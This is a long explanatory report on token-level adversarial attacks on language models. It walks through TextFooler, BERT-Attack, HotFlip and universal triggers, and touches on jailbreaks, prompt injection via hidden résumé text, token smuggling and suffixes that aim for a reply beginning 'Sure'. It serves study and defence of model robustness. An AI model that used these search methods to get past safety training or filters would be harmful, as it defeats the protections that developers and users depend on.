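# Token manipulation attacks on large language models and how they relate to prompt-based attacks

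## What a token is and what an attacker can change

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Because the network works on numbers, a separate program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into units called tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. A token can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. A token attack is an attempt to make the model fail by altering its input tokens or by searching for tokens that cause failures. Failure can mean mislabelling a film review, giving the wrong temperature in a translation, or answering a request that the developer trained the model to refuse.

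Researchers studied such attacks for years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They mostly targeted classifiers, programs that sort text into categories (positive or negative, spam or not), and much of the field's vocabulary still comes from that work.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A tokenizer might split the unfinished sentence "The lowest shelf is" into five tokens, "The", "low", "est", "shelf" and "is", and look up their numbers, 12, 480, 97, 1530 and 31. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The numbers are only labels, so entry 481 could be "Tuesday" even though entry 480 is "low".

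The model then replaces each label with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. With three numbers per token, "low" might become (0.9, 0.2, −0.4), though real models use thousands. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings, even if their meanings differ. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) notes that "fast" and "slow" often have similar embeddings.

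The layers of the network mix information between positions, so that the result at the last position depends on every token before it. That result is again a list of numbers. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe the final step as a comparison: the model compares its output with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score *s*, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

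p(token) = exp(s of that token) / sum of exp(s) over all tokens

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "empty" with a score of 2, "full" with 1 and "purple" with 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation for each later token in the reply.

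An attacker who can only type text can influence the model only through the choice of input tokens. Replacing "low" with "high" changes the embedding at one position, but through the mixing layers it can change every score that follows.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Tokenizers use pieces of words, such as "low" and "est" for "lowest", because a vocabulary of whole words can never be complete and a vocabulary of single letters makes every text very long. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addressed this problem in translation software, whose vocabularies were typically limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words, while German kept producing new compounds. The paper adapted byte-pair encoding, a compression method from 1994. The adapted procedure starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbours in a body of text,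 merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats.

Their sample code uses a text with four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A special mark closes each word. The first five merges come out like this:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + end mark | 9 | est (word-final) |
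| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The 9 is six occurrences of "newest" plus three of "widest". The order of merges matters. At first, "w" and "e" are adjacent eight times, more often than "l" and "o". Six of those are in "newest", where the first merge uses up the "e", so only two remain.

The designer chooses when to stop merging, and the final vocabulary is the starting characters plus one entry per merge. To tokenize a new word, the program splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" never occurs in the toy text, but the program can still build it from two known pieces, "low" and "est". Many current tokenizers, including GPT-4's, start with bytes instead of characters so that they can encode any text. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries.

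Two things about this procedure matter for attackers. The first is that the pieces "lo", "w" and "est" also spell "lowest", as do six single letters. The tokenizer normally produces just one of the possible splits, the canonical tokenization, and the model sees little else in training; the other splits are the raw material of a later attack. The second is that merging goes by frequency alone. Nobody has to check that an entry is a sensible unit, or that the model will see it often enough to learn a good embedding for it. (Developers also add some entries by hand, control tokens, which mark structure such as the start of a user's turn.)

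### Why text cannot be nudged

Attacks on image classifiers came first, and they rely on making tiny numerical changes to the input, which text does not allow. An image is a grid of brightness values, and a pixel can go from 128 to 129 without anyone seeing it. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute which direction to move each pixel to raise the error, and then move every pixel slightly in that direction. In a well-known demonstration, adding a faint pattern made this way changed a classifier's output from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, although people still saw a panda.

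The same kind of small change doesn't work for the token "low" in text. Token numbers are labels with no meaningful order, so moving from 480 to 481 is not a small step. Changing the embedding from (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) to (0.91, 0.2, −0.4) is a small step, but no token has the new embedding. The nearest token is almost certainly still "low", so converting the result back into text undoes the change. Someone running the model on their own machine can feed it the altered embedding anyway, but someone typing into a chat window can't. The smallest possible edit to the text inserts, deletes or swaps a whole token, and a human reader can often see it.

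The attacker also has too many possible strings to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible strings. Replacing just one token in a given string gives about two million alternatives, and scoring each one exactly requires a run of the model.

Attackers can still use gradients, the same calculations that guide attacks on images, but only to estimate which whole-token swaps look promising. This estimate assumes that the loss (the attacker's measure of how far the output is from the goal) is close to linear around the current input, and that nothing else in the input changes. The searches usually succeed even though, according to Roth and colleagues, probably neither assumption holds in most cases.

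### Safety training, and the words for breaking it

A model trained only to predict text will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one, so developers train it further. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answers people prefer more probable. The preferred answers include refusals of harmful requests.

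A model generates a refusal one token at a time, like any other text. Training has made it more likely to begin its response to a harmful request with something like "I can't help with that" and less likely to begin with "Sure". But training may not have removed the model's ability to answer, so an input that shifts the probabilities back can also bring back the answer. Many providers also use filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs.

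*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a convenient reference for the terms below. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. The attacker is the user, who is trying to get around the developer's restrictions. *Prompt injection* exploits applications that combine untrusted text with a prompt written by someone more trusted. The model then obeys the untrusted text as if it came from the user or developer. The injected text may come directly from the user, or from a document or web page that the model processes for the user, in which case the user can be the victim. For example, some job applicants have hidden white text in their résumés asking the screening software for a good rating.

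Both definitions depend on who is attacking, what they are trying to get through, and whose defenses they are trying to bypass, not on how the text looks. A jailbreak can therefore be a role-play in good English or a string of garbled tokens.

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Levels of access between these two are called grey-box. Black-box access also varies. Vassilev and colleagues note that some services return the probabilities of output tokens along with the text, or let the user raise and lower the chance of particular tokens. A number that changes slightly with each edit is far more useful to an attacker running a search than a refusal alone.

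An attack *transfers* when it works on a model other than the one it was built on. Transfer makes white-box methods relevant to closed products, because an attacker can build an attack on a model with public weights and then try it on a commercial one.

The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wanted. In *TextAttack*, a paper on a toolkit for attacking language models, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested a small film-review classifier that was right on 77.3% of ordinary sentences. Under an attack called DeepWordBug, which makes typing-error edits such as swapping two letters, accuracy fell to 23.5%. The attack therefore succeeded on about 70% of the sentences that the classifier had originally got right.

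An attack's success rate is harder to pin down for chatbots, because someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful and the rate depends heavily on how many tries are allowed. An attack that works one time in ten has a success rate of 10% per try, but if an evaluator allows five independent tries per request and counts any success, the rate rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Two published rates are comparable only if both were counted the same way.

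### Four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues built their toolkit on the observation that most attacks on text are combinations of a few interchangeable parts. There are four:

- a **goal**, a test on the model's output that decides whether the attack has worked;
- the **changes allowed**, such as swapping a word for a synonym or deleting a character;
- the **constraints**, which rule out some of the results, for example because the grammar breaks or the meaning drifts;
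- a **search method**, which decides what to try next.

*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines S(x) as the set of all altered versions of a text x that the allowed changes can reach and that satisfy the constraints. The attacker looks for an x′ in S(x) that meets the goal. If each word in a four-word sentence has three synonyms, the allowed changes give 4⁴ − 1 = 255 altered versions. A constraint that only one word may change leaves 12, and an attacker can try them all. With longer texts and looser constraints, trying every version becomes impossible, and the choice of search method starts to matter.

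Roth and colleagues illustrate an attack's goal, its change to the input and its constraints with an English-to-German translation program. The goal is to get "22°C" into the German output. The input is "Save me it's over 100°F". The attack changes "100°F" to "102°F", and the translation then gives the mild temperature of 22°C. Whether this is a valid attack depends on the constraints. It is valid if the altered text only has to look unsuspicious to a human, but not if the text has to keep its exact meaning, because the temperature in it has changed.

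The toolkit breaks sixteen published attacks into their parts. Four of them give an idea of the spread:

| Attack | Goal | Changes allowed | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Wrong label | Insert, delete, swap or replace characters | Limit on the number of character edits | Most influential words first |
| Alzantot and colleagues' attack | Wrong label | Swap words for near neighbours in embedding space | Share of words changed, fluency, closeness of the new word | Genetic algorithm, which breeds the best candidates |
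| HotFlip (word version) | Wrong label | Swap words that the gradient picks out | Closeness of the new word, same part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search, which keeps several candidates at once |
| Morpheus | Worst possible translation score | Change word endings, such as singular to plural | None beyond the toolkit's defaults | Greedy, taking the best change each time |

The scheme can describe attacks on chatbots as well as classifiers. The goal might be a reply that begins with "Sure", which Vassilev and colleagues list among the usual goals of optimisation-based attacks. The allowed changes might cover only a string after the request, with no constraint that the string make sense. However, Roth and colleagues found that the scheme does not apply straightforwardly to attackers who train a second model to write the adversarial text, because the search then happens largely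 during training.

### Two senses of "token manipulation"

The phrase "token manipulation" has a narrow meaning and a broad one, and readers who move between sources will meet both.

The narrow meaning of "token manipulation" became common largely through *Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, an October 2023 post by Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI. Weng sorts attacks into five types. In token manipulation, the attacker alters a small fraction of the tokens so that the model fails while the text keeps its original meaning, and needs only black-box access to do so. Gradient-based attacks and jailbreak prompting are separate types. The remaining two, human and model red-teaming, are ways of organising the search for attacks. In a standard example of token manipulation in this narrow sense, from Morris and colleagues, a classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence and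 "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%.

The attacker has to keep the meaning in cases like that one. If the attacker had written "terrible" and the label had flipped, the classifier would have been right. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 6 Adversarial Attacks against LLMs* (2024) states the rule that a typical human should not make the mistake that the altered text causes the model to make. An attacker who wants a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse has no correct label to preserve. The attacker has to preserve the request, but any text added around it can be nonsense.

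The broad sense covers any attack on the token sequence. Roth and colleagues' term "token-modification attack" is close to this. It includes edits at any scale from characters to phrases, with or without gradients, and even swaps made without trying to preserve meaning. They also give a good reason not to divide attacks as Weng does, which is that many attacks differ in a single part, so a trivial modification can move an algorithm from one category to another. For example, an attacker who swaps synonyms and scores them by querying the model is doing token manipulation in Weng's sense. If the same attacker gets access to the weights and ranks the same synonyms by gradient, the attack counts as a different type, even though the altered sentence may be identical.

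This report uses "token attack" broadly to include synonym swaps, strings found using gradients, unusual splits of an unchanged text, and the use of abnormal vocabulary entries, whether or not the result reads as sensible language. A *prompt attack* works through the meaning of the text. The term "token smuggling" can mislead. Vassilev and colleagues list it among manual jailbreaks, and it means breaking a sensitive word into substrings. This changes the tokens, but it succeeds only if the model can reassemble the pieces and recover their meaning.

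## Swapping words for synonyms: TextFooler and BERT-Attack

The best-known token attacks, in the narrow sense of the term, replace a few words of a text with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of these attacks, TextFooler. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept the same general procedure but changed how the replacement words are found. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) still treats both as methods to improve on.

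Both papers mainly attacked BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned by predicting words hidden from it in ordinary text. It doesn't write replies, but developers can train it further on labelled examples to classify text, and the resulting classifiers were among the best available at the time. In both papers, the attacker has black-box access and sees the classifier's chosen label and its probability for each label.

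### Finding the words that matter

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how the classifier's output changes. Write F_Y(X) for the probability that the classifier gives the correct label Y on text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. The importance of w is then

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion alone flips the prediction to some other label Z, TextFooler also adds the rise in Z's probability:

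I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

Take the review "The plot is thin but the cast is delightful", and suppose a classifier rates it positive with probability 0.80 and negative with 0.20. (The probabilities here and in the next steps are invented.)

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| delightful | 0.30 | (0.80 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.20) = 1.00 |
| cast | 0.74 | 0.06 |
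| plot | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| thin | 0.90 | −0.10 |

TextFooler skips common words such as "the", "is" and "but", because replacing them often makes the sentence ungrammatical. It therefore tries "delightful" first, then "cast". An attacker with the model's weights could get a similar ranking from gradients, without deleting any words.

Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. With it, BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

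### Finding a replacement

For the top-ranked word, TextFooler looks up the 50 nearest words in an embedding space and keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and 1 means the same direction. TextFooler uses *counter-fitted* embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" apart.

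The candidates then pass through two filters. The first removes those that are a different part of speech from the original word. The second uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and removes candidates that change those numbers too much. In the paper's pseudocode, the second filter compares each new version with the text as altered so far rather than the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up.

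Suppose the candidates for "delightful" are "delight", "delicious", "charming" and "pleasing". The part-of-speech filter removes "delight", and the sentence filter removes "delicious". TextFooler then queries the classifier with the other two. The probability of a positive label is 0.72 with "charming" and 0.58 with "pleasing". Neither flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "pleasing", which lowers the probability more, and moves on to "cast". Replacing "cast" with "casting" lowers the probability to 0.41, and replacing it with "actors" lowers it to 0.46. Both flip the label, so TextFooler picks the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original, say "actors". The final sentence is "The plot is thin but the actors is pleasing", which the classifier labels negative.

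The result has a grammatical error that the part-of-speech filter missed because "cast" and "actors" are both nouns. Real outputs contain many such errors.

### Letting BERT propose the words

An embedding table lists the same neighbours for "cast" in a film review as in a text about fishing. BERT-Attack instead uses a copy of BERT, in its original word-predicting form, to find words that suit each position in the sentence. To measure a word's importance, it replaces the word with a blank placeholder, whereas TextFooler deletes it.

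BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible when it uses BERT to generate replacements, instead of hiding the word and having the model fill the gap. If the attack hid "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving the word visible keeps the suggestions closer to it and lets a single run of BERT cover every position in the text. BERT doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, however, so for reviews the attack also removes known antonyms from the suggestions.

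Replacing a word that BERT's tokenizer splits into several pieces takes more computation, because BERT makes suggestions for each piece. The attack combines these suggestions and ranks the combinations by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. With 48 suggestions per piece, a two-piece word has 2,304 combinations and a three-piece word has 110,592. TextAttack, the toolkit from the previous section, includes a warning that its version of BERT-Attack is very slow, along with advice to allow fewer candidates.

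The two attacks compare as follows against BERT classifiers. In the SNLI task, the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attacks here edit the second sentence.

| Task | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
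| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% | 15.4% |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 18.5% | 12.4% |

The fake-news articles average 885 words, so BERT-Attack changed about ten words in each, while TextFooler changed about a hundred. BERT-Attack also needed fewer queries per film review, 454 compared with TextFooler's 1,134. The altered texts did not transfer well between film-review classifiers. In Jin and colleagues' tests, two older types of network still correctly classified about 85% of the reviews altered to fool BERT.

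### Are the swaps really synonyms?

An accuracy of 11% reveals a weakness in the model only if people would still give the altered texts their original labels, so both teams checked this with human judges. Jin and colleagues' judges gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time, and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1. Li and colleagues' judges labelled 91% of the original film reviews correctly and 85% of the altered ones. On pairs of sentences like those in SNLI, their accuracy fell further, from 90% on the originals to 70% on the altered versions.

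Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) reported much worse results in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. People tend to call two long passages "similar" if only a few words differ, so Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 as the pass mark, TextFooler averaged 3.28. In half of its outputs, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original text. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

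They then built a stricter version of the attack, TFAdjusted. It has the same search but requires a word similarity of 0.9 and a sentence similarity of 0.98, and it rejects any swap that adds a grammatical error. The judges' average rating rose to about 4, and the attack success rate collapsed:

| Task | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
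| One-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Most of the drop in success comes from the word-similarity threshold. Without it, success on IMDB reviews went back up to 87.1%, while removing the grammar check barely changed the success rate (15.0%). According to comments in TextAttack's version of the attack, the original released code used a threshold of 0.5, not the 0.7 stated in the TextFooler paper. The code also left out a division by π in the sentence filter, which made that filter stricter than intended.

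Loose constraints can also make an attack's search method look better than it is. TextFooler had reported higher success than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm. Morris and colleagues used TextAttack to run both searches under TextFooler's constraints. The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate, 95.0% to 91.1%, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest claim against these attacks. Hauser and colleagues showed people single swaps with a few words of context and asked whether the meaning survived. On average, people at least somewhat agreed that it did for 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 7% of BERT-Attack's. A successful attack usually needs several swaps, and it is valid only if every swap preserves the meaning. If each swap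 is acceptable with probability 0.24, independently of the others, two swaps are both acceptable 5.8% of the time, and three are all acceptable 1.4% of the time. Averaging over the number of swaps each attack makes, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve meaning, and under 2% of BERT-Attack's.

They acknowledge that the independence assumption is rough, and the standard is demanding. A swap can change a review's meaning without changing whether it is favourable, so human judges could reject most of the swaps and still give most of the reviews their old labels. How much these changes in meaning matter depends on the task. In *AdvExpander* (2020), people judging whether two questions mean the same thing were right on only 71.5% of TextFooler's altered pairs, partly because of swaps like "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

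Much of the trouble starts with the candidate lists. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) checked such lists against WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a synonym in the right sense, while "urge" matches a different sense of "recommend". Of the 30 nearest words in TextFooler's embedding space, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong one. BERT's suggestions with the original word left visible averaged only 0.14 and 0.58. WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, so these counts are probably too low, but not by enough to fill a list of 30.

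Hauser and colleagues also found that a simple defence works. They trained BERT on extra copies of its training texts with random similar words swapped in. To classify a new text, they made eight randomly altered versions and added up the model's outputs for them. When BERT classified news articles by topic, this defence cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 3.9%, while accuracy on unaltered text slipped from 94.6% to 93.8%. So the attacks seem to have succeeded largely by using odd wordings absent from BERT's training data.

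These attacks can still be useful when the altered text is ungrammatical. A spammer only needs a message that gets past the filter and that the recipient can understand, so "the actors is pleasing" would do. Constraints on meaning and grammar matter more if a careful reader will see the text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) showed texts from nine word-based attacks to 378 people, who recognised 60.3% of the altered ones as the work of a computer.

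### Synonyms and typos in large language models

A chatbot can classify text without special training. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a setup in which the user supplies an instruction along with the text, and a program converts the model's answer into a label. TextFooler needs probabilities to rank words, but the answer often comes without them. An attacker can also target the instruction.

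*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark first called PromptBench, attacked the instruction and left the texts unchanged. One altered instruction can spoil the answers for every text that follows it. Averaged over models and 13 datasets, TextFooler's edits cut performance by 31% and BERT-Attack's by 33%, while two attacks that introduce typos cut it by 21% and 17%. Across all the attacks tested, the average loss was 69% for Vicuna, a small open model, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure may understate its weakness, because running the search on GPT-4 cost too much and the team reused instructions built against ChatGPT.

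More recent measurements mostly apply edits without searching for the most damaging one, so they show how fragile a model is to ordinary noise, not what a determined attacker could achieve. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, before and after edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. It grouped the edits by type and recorded the drop in accuracy from the worst edit in each group. Word-level noise, such as typos, split words and extra spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 and between 7.1 and 9.4 for the open models, so the leading commercial models were little better protected than the open ones.

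Rewording did much less harm to most of the models. The most harmful kind of paraphrase, which includes vocabulary changes, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and the open models' scores by at most 1.2. GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points, though it ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions easier by cleaning up their wording.

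Tokenization is one likely reason for the difference. "Delightful" and "pleasing" are both common in training text, but a misspelling such as "delihgtful" has no vocabulary entry, so the tokenizer breaks it into fragments that seldom appear together. In Romanou and colleagues' tests on two large open models, accuracy fell more or less steadily as they added typos. Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4 under three of the most harmful kinds of word-level noise.

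*Code Roulette* (2025) found the same ordering in programming. Typos in a request changed the code that models wrote far more than synonyms or paraphrases did. (The study measured how similar the new code was to the old, and different code can still be correct.)

Grading is an exception. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) used a language model to mark student answers, and swapping synonyms into the answers reduced the reliability of the marks more than typos did. Some of the answers counted as wrongly rejected contained a "synonym" that changed the meaning or broke the grammar, as many of TextFooler's do, so the model may have been right to mark them down.

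## Choosing tokens by gradient: HotFlip and universal triggers

TextFooler and BERT-Attack query the classifier for every replacement they try. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead estimate the effect of every possible replacement from a single calculation. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for text classifiers, and many later attacks use versions of it, including GCG, the 2023 algorithm that finds adversarial suffixes for chatbots.

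### Estimating the effect of a swap

HotFlip mainly targeted a classifier that reads single characters, so its tokens are letters and punctuation marks. The method represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the entry for that token is 1 and the others are 0. If the vocabulary is "a", "c" and "t", then "c" is (0, 1, 0), and the word "cat" is (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1).

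The attacker wants to raise the loss J, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass (the calculation used in training to adjust the weights) give the gradient of J. For each entry of each one-hot vector, the gradient gives the rate at which J changes as that entry increases.

Swapping one symbol for another lowers the old symbol's entry from 1 to 0 and raises the new symbol's entry from 0 to 1. If J were linear, the change in loss would be the new symbol's gradient minus the old symbol's gradient, both taken at the position of the swap:

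change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x(new) − ∂J/∂x(old)

Suppose a toy classifier labels "cat" as an animal with probability 0.60, which is a loss of 0.51, and the backward pass gives these invented gradients:

| Position | Current letter | Gradient for "a" | Gradient for "c" | Gradient for "t" | Best swap | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | c to t | 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 |
| 2 | a | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | a to t | 1.0 − 0.7 = +0.3 |
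| 3 | t | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | t to c | −0.3 − (−0.1) = −0.2 |

HotFlip would change "cat" to "tat", which raises the predicted loss by 0.7, more than any other swap. The largest gradient in the table, 1.0, belongs to "t" in the second position, but putting a "t" there also removes an "a" with a gradient of 0.7, so the predicted increase is only 0.3. For "tat", the predicted loss is 0.51 + 0.7 = 1.21, equivalent to a probability of 0.30 for "animal". The true probability might be different, such as 0.40, because a gradient describes very small changes, while a swap changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1.

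To make several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps the *b* most promising altered texts, computes new gradients for each, and adds up the predicted gains from successive edits. For *r* edits, this takes on the order of *br* forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the exact loss of every possible change would take on the order of *brL*|V| forward passes, where *L* is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With a beam of 10, five edits, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, compared with about 700,000 forward passes for the exact method.

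### A few wrong letters in a news article

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level network that sorted news articles into world, sports, business and science/technology. They allowed a change only if the resulting string was not in the classifier's word vocabulary, which made changes less likely to turn one real word into another. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label of an article about Soweto from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

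With a beam of 10 and a limit of 10% of the characters, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of them to get a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. It still fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label.

The method is fast enough to generate attacks during training, so the team also used it as a defence. They trained new classifiers on altered texts and then attacked them, this time allowing substitutions only and setting no confidence threshold:

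| Training | Errors on ordinary articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's changes helped most and even reduced errors on ordinary articles, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute its continued success mainly to the model being trained on a weaker attack than the one used in testing. To save time, the training procedure made all its substitutions at once from a single gradient, while the test attack used the full beam search.

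The alterations affected people far less than the network. Crowd workers labeled 600 articles, half of them altered in ways that fooled the classifier. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean articles and 85.71% on the altered ones. Readers can see that "loral" is a misspelling of "local". The network, however, computes a new representation for any string of letters, and the known words nearest to its representation of "loral" included "moral" and "coral".

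The same estimate works for whole words, with one entry per word in each one-hot vector. It lets an attacker search for swaps with little computation, but few swaps preserve meaning and grammar well enough, which was also a problem for TextFooler. Under constraints similar to TextFooler's, including a word similarity of at least 0.8, Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. In some of the 41, the attack replaced a positive word in a negative review with an even more positive one, such as "good" with "terrific".

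### One trigger for every input

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) got around the shortage of acceptable swaps by leaving the original text alone and adding a few tokens, called the trigger, before or after it. The trigger has to cause the same failure on any input, but it doesn't have to preserve a meaning or make sense. The idea came from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which found single faint patterns that made an image classifier mislabel most of the photographs they were added to.

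The attacker needs a model's weights to build a trigger but not to use it, so one person can publish a trigger for anyone to paste. Formally, the attacker looks for the trigger t_adv that minimises

E over t in T of [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here f is the model, t is a text from the collection T, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, and L is the loss measured against that output. This search lowers the loss on a wrong label chosen by the attacker, whereas HotFlip raised the loss on the correct label. E is the average over all the texts, which favours triggers that work broadly. Suppose one trigger gives the wanted label a probability of 0.9 on the first of two texts and 0.1 on the second. Its losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. A trigger that reaches 0.5 on both texts has an average loss of 0.69, so the search selects it over the first.

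Wallace and colleagues wrote HotFlip's estimate in terms of embeddings. Looking up a token's embedding gives the same result as multiplying its one-hot vector by the table of all embeddings, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain. By the chain rule, the gradient for a token's one-hot entry is therefore the dot product of that token's embedding with the gradient at the embedding layer. The estimate becomes

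change in L ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position, averaged over a batch of texts. Suppose ∇L is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), the current token "the" has the embedding (0.2, 0.1, 0.3), and a candidate has (−0.4, 0.6, −0.1). The dot products are 0.6 for "the" and −1.0 for the candidate, so the predicted change is −1.6, a large improvement for the attacker.

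The search runs as follows:

1. Put a filler such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch.
2. Compute the average gradient at each position of the trigger.
3. Rank the whole vocabulary for a position by the estimate and keep the best candidates, 20 for film reviews and 100 for the language model GPT-2.
4. Run the model with each candidate in place and keep the trigger, or the few triggers, with the lowest actual loss. Do the same for the next position.
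5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Ranking the vocabulary takes less computation than one forward pass, so nearly all the computation is in step 4. That step is necessary because the estimate is often wrong about which token is best. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the estimated rankings with the true ones on models that search document collections. The estimate ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time, but in the top ten 58% of the time.

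Cardoso and colleagues found an even noisier signal when trying to activate a chosen internal feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among the candidates sampled by gradient, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, though the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. The estimate therefore works best as a quick way to draw up a shortlist. *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that such estimates are most accurate for tokens whose embeddings are close to the current token's, and limits its search to those tokens.

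### Entailment, question answering and GPT-2

Placing three unrelated words in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. The team had excluded words with an obvious sentiment, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would prove little.

The strongest results came from SNLI, a task also used to test TextFooler, in which a model labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Wallace and colleagues used the gradients of two models, ESIM and DA, to search for single words to put in front of the second sentence. They kept a third model, DA-ELMo, out of the search to test whether the attack transferred. For each label, the table gives each model's accuracy with no added word and with one of the most damaging words.

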